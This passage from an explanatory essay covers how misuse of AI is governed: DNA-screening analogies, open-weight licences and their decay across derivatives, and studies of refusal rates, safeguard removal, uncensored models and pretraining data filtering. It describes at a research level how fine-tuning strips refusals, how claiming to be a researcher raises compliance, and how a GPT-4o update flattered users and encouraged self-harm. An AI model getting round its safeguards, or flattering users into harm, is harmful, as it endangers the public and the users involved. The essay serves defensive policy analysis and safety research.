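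*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) includes the industry's reply. Several consortium members had recognised the sequences and shipped them anyway. Each piece was harmless by itself and legal to sell, and no firm could see what the customer had bought elsewhere. The members also said that if they demanded proof of authorisation for legal orders, customers would go to less careful rivals. Only one of the 36 suppliers asked for such proof. It was worried about ricin, a plant toxin also included in the test, and sent the influenza fragments without comment.

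This reply changes what the test measured, because for most suppliers the researchers could not tell whether screening had missed the order or the company had noticed it and sold the DNA anyway. They learned more about suppliers outside the consortium by placing new orders with eight American ones, some weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to every supplier. All eight shipped the orders.

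Two caveats apply to the result of 36 out of 38, though neither explains it away. The virus is less dangerous today than in 1918, because related strains have left people with some immunity, and turning DNA into an infectious virus takes further skill. Esvelt also helped found SecureDNA, a free screening system that the article recommends.

Events in France suggest that the obstacle to screening was commercial. French law covers certain longer fragments and makes suppliers criminally liable. When this became widely known in 2024, screening spread markedly among companies that sold to French researchers, including some that had earlier turned down free screening tools. That explains why the consortium had itself asked Congress for regulation, since careful sellers no longer lose business by screening when a rule binds every seller.

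The United States has moved part of the way toward requiring DNA screening. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, but it came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for screening, sets out the terms. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check customers and report suspicious orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

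Screening rules tied to federal funding do not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would cover every supplier. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have their own interest in this law, because if suppliers screen DNA orders, less depends on what the companies' models refuse.

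The European Union's proposed Biotech Act goes further than the American policy. It would require everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that adoption is expected in 2027. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. Elsewhere there is often no policy at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

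Mandatory screening imposes a heavier burden than voluntary screening did. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting from the journal *Science* to Chinese readers, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who doubts that NIST will get the money for all it must do in a short time. Esvelt expects much more work for universities' biosafety officers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big suppliers can absorb the expense more easily than small ones and could eventually have the market to themselves.

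### Who is in a position to refuse?

Enforcement was possible in all three cases because users depended on another party to get what they wanted. A crawler needs a server to send it the page, a spammer needs a mail provider to deliver the message, and the customer with the false name needed a manufacturer. Each of these parties could refuse without finding the offender, proving intent or waiting for a court.

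But these parties did not all have the same reason to refuse, which probably accounts for much of the difference in how they behaved.

| Case | Who can refuse | Who suffers if they don't | What refusal costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The website or its network provider | The website | Visitors from search and AI services |
| Email | The recipient's mail provider | The provider's own customers | Complaints about lost messages |
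| Synthetic DNA | The manufacturer | The public | The sale |
| Hosted AI model | The operator | Mostly the public | The customer |
| Downloaded model on the user's own computer | Nobody, once the download is complete | Mostly the public | Does not apply |

Websites and mail providers built barriers without waiting for a law because they were protecting themselves or the people who paid them. DNA manufacturers were protecting strangers at the expense of their own sales. Some did so for almost two decades, but competition limited how far they could go. The operator of a hosted AI model is in much the same position as the DNA manufacturers. It can refuse any request and has a reputation to protect, but a customer it turns away can try a competitor. An intermediary can therefore enforce safeguards, but whether it does can depend on a law that also binds its competitors.

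Only AI systems used through a service have a provider that can check every request. Misuse of a downloaded copy may still face a check later. A fraudulent email written with a downloaded model has to get through the victim's spam filter, and a DNA sequence designed with one has to be sent to a manufacturer or made on a synthesis machine. Attack code for a hospital's remote-login software has to get past only the hospital's own defences.

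None of the three histories applies fully to AI. A crawler has to request each new page, and the website can refuse any request, whereas someone who has downloaded a model never has to come back. A single crawler that ignores the rules also does little harm, so websites could rely on voluntary compliance for decades before putting up barriers.

An email filter protects the recipient, who welcomes it, whereas an AI operator has to inspect requests from its own customers, who may resent the inspection. Mail providers can also tolerate a filter that misses one message in a thousand, because the recipient deletes that message.

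DNA orders resemble dangerous AI requests most closely in their stakes, but they are easier to check. Each order specifies a sequence that a program can compare with a list of known pathogens. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous questions, and a network defender may ask for the same code as an attacker. Somebody also has to physically make the DNA, while anyone who has a file of model weights can copy it for almost nothing.

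The benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, is the closest equivalent in biology to a downloaded model. The new American policy requires such machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The manufacturer can build that refusal into the hardware, but an open-weight developer sells no hardware. The rule also covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, worries about the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but do not have to. Open-weight developers cannot make that offer, because a user who gives up one copy of a model can keep another.

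## Do licences and acceptable-use policies govern open-weight models?

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer refuse access to them, but it can attach conditions to their use. Copyright law generally forbids people to copy somebody else's work without permission, which a licence grants. An ordinary open-source licence, such as the MIT or Apache licence, lets anyone use the work for any purpose. A behavioural-use licence also lets anyone use the model, but prohibits certain uses. These restrictions are a behavioural safeguard, whether the developer lists them in the licence itself or in a separate acceptable-use policy.

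### What the user agrees to

Users accept Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) by clicking a button or simply by using the files. They may then copy, alter and share the model without paying, as long as they follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Anyone who passes on Llama or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the files and stop using them. Users also promise to protect Meta against claims by other people that arise from their use. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 came out need Meta's separate permission, a condition that has more to do with competition than with harm. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires users to follow the acceptable-use policy.

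Many smaller developers use Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), a family of behavioural-use licences with largely standard clauses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, describe a website that assembles a RAIL from ten compulsory clauses and up to 15 optional ones. People made 308 licences with it in 14 months. They often chose clauses against disinformation, but chose clauses about warfare, injury or death less often. The researchers think users saw these harms as less likely for a model that produces text, rather than less serious.

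Different licences overlap a good deal in their wording. The RAIL of BigScience, an international research group, forbids using its model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama bans conduct that would "promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of people. Google's policy for its Gemma models bans content that helps people "intimidate, abuse, or insult others".

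### How common are these licences?

McDuff and colleagues also examined 1,704,180 model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% of models had behavioural-use licences and 61.5% had ordinary open-source ones. These must be shares of the licensed repositories, because 61.5% of all the repositories would be more than a million. So about 79,000 models had a behavioural-use licence, which is fewer than one in twenty of all the repositories. More than a million repositories had no licence.

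This count gives an abandoned student project the same weight as a model that thousands of people build on, so it is a poor measure of how much AI use the licences cover. The trend is also uncertain. An earlier study by McDuff and others found that the share had risen from almost nothing to more than 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. They describe adoption as still increasing, but if both studies counted the same way, the share has fallen.

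Some developers have changed their minds about restrictions. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The image model Stable Diffusion went from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back again.

### Acceptable-use policies and their enforcement

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Twelve of the developers released the weights of their main models. Together the policies contained 127 different restrictions. Twenty-six policies banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 banned harassment. Only seven explicitly mentioned weapons, although all 30 had a general ban on illegal content.

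Developers of open-weight models imposed an average of 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Klyman offers several explanations. Many open-weight developers copied the standard RAIL list, and many others had no policy, so they were left out of the average. Klyman also suggests that a developer who can't enforce a ban against individual users loses little by adding another.

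A list of forbidden uses matters less if the developer does nothing about violations. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose, has covered enforcement since 2023. That year, according to a post by Klyman, three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users any reason for enforcement actions. In 2024, ten of 14 disclosed at least some general details about enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI. Disclosure increased partly because companies now wrote their own reports for the index and could add information they had never published.

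*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, does not show clear progress. A company could earn up to five points for its acceptable-use policy: two for disclosing who may use the model and for what, two for disclosing how and how often it enforces the policy, and one for disclosing regional differences. All 13 companies earned the first two points and disclosed their forbidden uses. Meta earned no others, so it disclosed neither how nor how often it enforced its policy. Anthropic earned all five. Another five companies earned four, so each must have disclosed something about enforcement. The remaining six earned three, and their third point could have been for either enforcement or regional differences.

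Between six and 12 of the 13 companies therefore disclosed something about enforcement, compared with ten of 14 the year before, when the index asked somewhat different questions. OpenAI clearly disclosed much less about enforcement than in 2024, when it described automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans.

### Do the terms stay attached?

A fine-tuned model keeps many of the original model's abilities, but its weights don't contain the licence. Whoever publishes the derivative has to attach the terms again, and so does everyone who builds on it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the terms remain visible.

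Researchers listed all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used the repositories' metadata, descriptions and names to work out which models came from which, and found 1,033,781 links between a model and its direct parent. A program then searched the licence texts for bans on harmful uses. To test the program, the researchers had a person and a language model label 200 licences and settled the disagreements by discussion. The program found 81 of the 89 licences with such bans and wrongly flagged three of the other 111.

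Xu and colleagues began their main analysis with 1,916 models that had a visible restriction and no parent model. These had 133,812 descendants within ten steps, counting each fine-tune, merge, compression or similar change as one step. The team then took two separate measurements.

The first was the share of descendants that still showed a restriction. It fell quickly, and a curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps fitted the decline closely (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). If the curve starts at 100%, the share left after h steps is

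2^(−h/1.31).

That gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The restriction is no longer visible if the new publisher attaches no licence or one that allows everything. Descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all showed large losses, though at different rates.

The second measurement was the share of descendants that an outsider could audit, meaning that public records were enough to determine which terms applied. A model failed this test if it had no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors had none, or if it merged models whose terms conflicted and the records could not settle the conflict. A derivative can therefore pass even if somebody has removed its visible restriction by relabelling it with the MIT licence, while one that repeats the restriction faithfully can fail because an ancestor has no recognisable licence.

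Only 38% of descendants were auditable after one step. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which no more than 20% of models can be audited.

Where the horizon falls depends on that 20% threshold. A 30% threshold moves it to the sixth step, and a 40% threshold moves it to the first. Most derivatives are within a few steps of the original, so the 38% figure probably matters more in practice than the collapse at step seven.

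Merging combines the weights of several parent models, which creates a problem when the parents have different terms. Xu and colleagues studied 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent. When the parents' terms conflicted, 6.6% of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restricted. The gap remained when they compared similar merges, but they could not fully rule out that the models' ages affected the result.

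These figures don't measure whether users obey the terms. Someone can commit fraud with a properly licensed model, or follow Meta's policy while using a copy with no licence attached. A restriction can also remain legally binding after it has disappeared from the public record. The audit provides no evidence about forbidden uses, but it bears indirectly on the duty to pass the agreement on, because someone who publishes a Llama derivative without the agreement may be in breach.

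### The comparison with software packages

Licence terms might weaken in any community where people freely reuse each other's work. To test this, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the programming language Python. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. They then followed the packages that depended on these, scoring each licence from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strictest).

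The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth step. An exponential curve fitted the scores badly (R² = 0.13). The researchers' explanation is that a software package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable file, so its origins are easy to trace, whereas a derivative model contains altered weights and its origins are visible only if somebody records them.

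That explanation is plausible, but the comparison supports it less firmly than the article suggests. The analysis left out packages with no identifiable licence, whereas missing licences were the main reason models became impossible to audit. It also tracked a different kind of licence term, since the GPL does not forbid harmful uses. The first step was about as damaging for software as for models, so the two differ only in what happened afterwards.

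Xu and colleagues also simulated rules that Hugging Face could adopt to repair the licence record. Making unlabelled models inherit their ancestors' terms left the horizon at seven steps, even when the rule was applied to half of them, because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to have a declared licence worked better. It moved the horizon to about 8.5 steps on average when applied to half of the unlabelled models, and to about 20 when applied to three-quarters. But this simulated rule treated a model as restricted whenever its ancestors had no clear terms, so part of the gain came from restrictions that no developer had written.

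### Who could go to court?

A developer that discovers a forbidden use might sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. The copyright claim depends on whether copyright protects weights, a question Klyman described as unsettled in 2024. Copyright generally requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights. If copyright does not protect them, people don't need a licence to copy them, and the developer cannot use copyright to enforce its conditions.

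Meta's agreement relies on contract as well as copyright, because it treats any use of the files as acceptance of its terms. A court might hold a company that downloaded Llama from Meta and clicked to accept the terms to that contract. It is less clear that a court would bind someone who found an unlabelled derivative three models removed from Llama and never saw the terms. The audit suggests there are many such derivatives.

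Klyman also cites a legal argument that RAIL restrictions fail even if copyright is no obstacle. On this view, the first recipient has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next one, and the original developer cannot sue later recipients. A person defrauded with the help of a model is normally not a party to its licence and would have to rely on other law. Enforcing the licence is therefore left to the developer, who usually loses little from the fraud and would have to pay for the lawsuit. Klyman notes that few people are employed to enforce these licences.

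A developer has to know about a breach before it can sue. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a project contains certain licensed code, but it is poor at revealing how people use that code. They suggest public forums for complaints, hidden fingerprints that identify a model's origin, and watermarks in its output. Fingerprints and watermarks would help connect a harmful text to a model, though somebody would still have to find the text and the person responsible. McDuff and colleagues favour wider use of such tools and built the licence website themselves, but they acknowledged in 2025 that the clauses had not been tested in court.

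### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools. A Meta director replied that any such use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A few days later, Meta announced that it would allow the American military to use its models.

Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, a critical article published that month, reports that Meta did not answer when the journalist asked how it enforced the policy's terms and how often. The journalist also found no public case of enforcement. This does not prove that Meta had never acted, because companies can settle such matters in private letters.

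Meta's policy gave it grounds to condemn the researchers' use of its models, and terms like those of Llama 3.2 would also have allowed it to end the agreement and demand that they delete their copies. If they refused, Meta could have sued in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the agreement. A Californian judgment would have been very hard to enforce against the Chinese military, and the models would have kept working in the meantime.

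### The case for keeping the licences

Supporters can accept all this and still want licences, because most users are neither soldiers nor criminals. Klyman expects the legal risk to make private companies comply with the terms. A company that sells a product built on Llama has a known name, customers who can see what it sells and a reputation to lose. It meets most of the conditions under which ranchers and diamond dealers behaved well. Even a small chance of having to delete the model its product runs on could make it careful.

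Klyman gives a reason to think that companies read the terms. Some developers may leave restrictions out because a cautious client's lawyers would otherwise recommend another model. But a company that dislikes one developer's terms can easily avoid them by choosing a model with none. Neither Klyman nor McDuff and colleagues measured how many companies comply, so the argument is based only on incentives.

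A second argument is that licences set norms. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, so its list of forbidden uses spread far beyond Meta. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation prefers very open models whose licences forbid unethical use. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but it does not require developers to enforce those policies.

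Licences can also support action later. A developer can withdraw permission from a company it has identified, and a model host can cite the terms when it removes a derivative. Both are easier if the terms are still attached to the model, so the record of those terms is worth improving even if it never deters criminals.

Acceptable-use policies mainly burden the people who obey them. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned activities that risk death or injury, and listed operating "heavy machinery" as an example without defining the term. Klyman points out that a company using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot could plausibly have breached the policy. Bans on drug-related content can likewise obstruct organisations that help drug users stay safe, even though a drug dealer with a downloaded copy of the model can ignore them.

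Licences are most likely to prevent harm that an established company would otherwise cause openly. The research institute AI2, for example, forbids military surveillance with its models, and a defence contractor might well respect that. Licences have the least effect on someone planning a serious crime in private, where a single breach can do the most damage. To stop that person, a developer needs a safeguard in the model itself. Meta tried to build one into Llama 2 by training it to refuse requests in much the same categories that its acceptable-use policy forbids.

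## Do a model's own safeguards survive once anyone can download it?

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects are copied along with them, whereas a licence can get lost as people copy and alter the model. This is an advantage only if the refusals work and nobody removes them.

### How often do intact models refuse?

In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies keep terrorists off their services, piloted a benchmark that measures how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The testers made each request once, without arguing with refusals, rewording the request or building up to it over several messages. A determined user would try these things and could probably get more help.

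The 27 models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. Almost a third of all responses gave real help towards making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would give. Two of the models were safety-modified and complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which lowered the average refusal rate. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused outright slightly more than 60% of the time.

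Refusals also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning by AI agents. Developers had apparently trained the models on the questions they expected.

The stated purpose of a request strongly affected compliance. The testers wrote requests in three versions: one admitted harmful intent, one gave no purpose and one claimed to come from a researcher. With the technical content unchanged, compliance rose from 17% for the harmful version to 42% for the researcher version. Some difference is sensible, because a model that ignored stated reasons would be less useful to the real researchers who ask such questions. But the model can't check the claim. An operator that verifies its customers can ask for proof of a research post, while a model on its own mainly restrains people who admit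 harmful intent.

Both open and closed models ranked among the safest in the pilot. Anthropic's closed model Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The pilot included only four closed models, too few to show how open and closed models compare in general. It also graded only answers, so operators got no credit for closing an account afterwards. Still, the results suggest that a developer's training affects safety more than whether the model is open or closed, as long as nobody alters the model.

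### Altered copies

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals while keeping most of its abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how widely this applies by altering 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters (weights). They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for no help to 1 for specific and convincing help. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities poses little threat. When they ignored this condition and pursued compliance alone, one model's test score fell from 59% to 18%.

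With the condition in place, all 21 models still reached scores above 0.74, including five that other researchers had trained to resist alteration. A few trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so larger models do not seem to be safer.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. The models became more willing to answer harmful requests after the team trained them further on harmless material. A company that adapts a model to its own business may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

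People who want a model that doesn't refuse requests rarely have to make one, because others publish theirs. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that their safeguards had been removed. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

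Hugging Face then held more than two million models, so these repositories made up fewer than one in 200. Their combined downloads only slightly exceeded those of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because one person can download the same file many times. The search terms included "roleplay", which does not always mean that a model has lost its refusals. But more than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware, which suits people who want to run a model where no operator can see them.

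Sokhansanj then put 50 prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, a category that included fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Size made no consistent difference, and a model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense.

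The study counted partial answers as compliance and did not measure whether an answer would have helped a criminal. Some prompts tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and breaking those rules is not necessarily harmful. Sokhansanj also compared the averages of two groups instead of comparing each copy with its own original. These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain but are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

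The number of altered models has grown since. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one common safety-modified type, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. This count overlaps with Sokhansanj's, which covered several types, so the two should not be added together. A tenfold rise in listings may not mean ten times as many distinct models. In Sokhansanj's data, a single account held 1,593 repositories, and many repositories contained compressed or repackaged versions of the same models.

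Some people have good reasons to want these models. Michigan Public mentions cybersecurity researchers, and police who might simulate terrorist attacks. Counts of models and downloads do not measure how much harm other people have done with them.

### No way to recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered through its own service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People download it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and take down its own copy of the old one, but it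 could not change or delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Withdrawing the official copy of a faulty model would still help. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible when its developer stops offering it, and most users would presumably prefer a corrected version. But anyone who wanted the faulty version could keep the old file or get it from someone else, so recalling an open-weight model is also a behavioural safeguard.

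Attackers also benefit more from time when a model's weights are public. The operator of a hosted model can respond to each new attack, but an open-weight developer has to choose protections before release, and those protections must withstand every method anyone invents for as long as people find the model useful. Because refusal training already fails against existing methods, researchers have tried to limit the knowledge a model contains, so that an attacker gains less by removing its refusals.

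### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal information it still contains. Unlearning tries to suppress the information itself after the main training run, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025). Filtering removes dangerous material from the text before the model is trained on it.

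O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone plan a biological attack. They designed the filter in two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. This cleared more than nine-tenths of the documents very cheaply.
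2. A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, judged the remaining documents by their meaning. That way, a document could mention a pathogen without the filter discarding it.

The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second step and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

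The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and tested them on related but fairly harmless knowledge, not on the ability to make a weapon. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model did not see the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

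To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the team trained the models further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), more than ten times what models with protections added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless text quickly undid those later protections but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where people reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors.

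O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a lot. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a person who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, because the dataset and tests they used cost their creators more than $200,000, even though the contents were fairly harmless. That expense might stop a lone amateur but would hardly stop a state.

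The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. This is a serious gap now that many models can search the web. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could use it without the model, but that is less reassuring if the person can't understand the papers they find.

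Another technique, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It stopped models from using the summaries and worked well alongside filtering. But every defence in the study failed when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied them with text. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores.

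Filtering has not worked well against toxic behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on behaviours that require precise knowledge. Specialist facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them, but a model needs no unusual knowledge to be abusive or willing to help a criminal.

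### Making the limit harder to undo

Filtering whole documents is crude, because a harmless article can contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

They measured the effect as a slowdown in learning: the computing power used to train a model on filtered text, divided by the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold when they filtered whole documents and more than 7,000-fold when they removed tokens. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. These models did slightly worse than unfiltered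 ones in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to restore a protected model to the level of an unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model with token filtering needed 13 times as much as one that had undergone unlearning. Some researchers had feared that filtering would make models harder to control, and whether it did depended on the kind of filtering. After the same refusal training, a model trained with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and was no more likely to refuse ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

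Filtering can also work on specialised biological models, which developers typically release with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models of 35 million to three billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at modelling viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. The study still calls robustly safeguarding open-weight models "an unsolved problem".

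In November 2026 Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but used some of the discarded ones in a different way. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting those documents. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers:

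| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering alone | Token filtering alone | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
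| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the amount needed by about 20, with little loss of general performance. The advantage grew with model size, but the researchers used somewhat different settings for the largest model, so the results are not perfectly comparable across sizes. The advantage would be very valuable if it kept growing in models hundreds of times larger, but nobody has shown that it does.

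Two million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen ordinary books, or roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. This figure is not comparable with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study, because the two studies covered different subjects and used models of different sizes. They also had different targets, since matching an unfiltered model at predicting text is not the same as answering questions correctly.

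Defences that developers add after the main training run have done worse. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, and none both reliably withstood a full-strength attempt to remove the refusals and kept the model useful. In one ready-made version of Llama, a defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Some defences helped against a much weaker attempt, in the best case cutting the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, so they might still limit accidental damage.

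Claims of tamper resistance deserve caution. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands of training steps, while other teams broke the best of them in several hundred. The filtering studies also relied on attacks chosen by their own researchers, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks could probably recover more of the filtered knowledge.

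### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot take weights back after releasing them, so it makes sense to find out beforehand what others could turn the model into. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a team at the company tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The team imagined an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They produced internal copies that almost never refused requests, and trained some to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

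Testing only the intact model is not enough. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored above OpenAI's human expert baseline, though it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

One of the two standards OpenAI compared the altered model with was its own threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, and the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the company's own biology tests and about as well on a set of outside ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the threshold either.

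The second standard was marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as the unaltered gpt-oss, or nearly as well. The altered version often scored slightly higher than other open-weight models, but OpenAI had not given them the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added.

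Other choices could have made the model look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues say that their training material was limited and their software tools fairly simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to publish, although it had an outside biosecurity group help with some of the tests.

The team itself points out another problem with marginal risk. If each release adds only a little to what is already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming to matter. That is a reason to judge a model by its absolute abilities as well.

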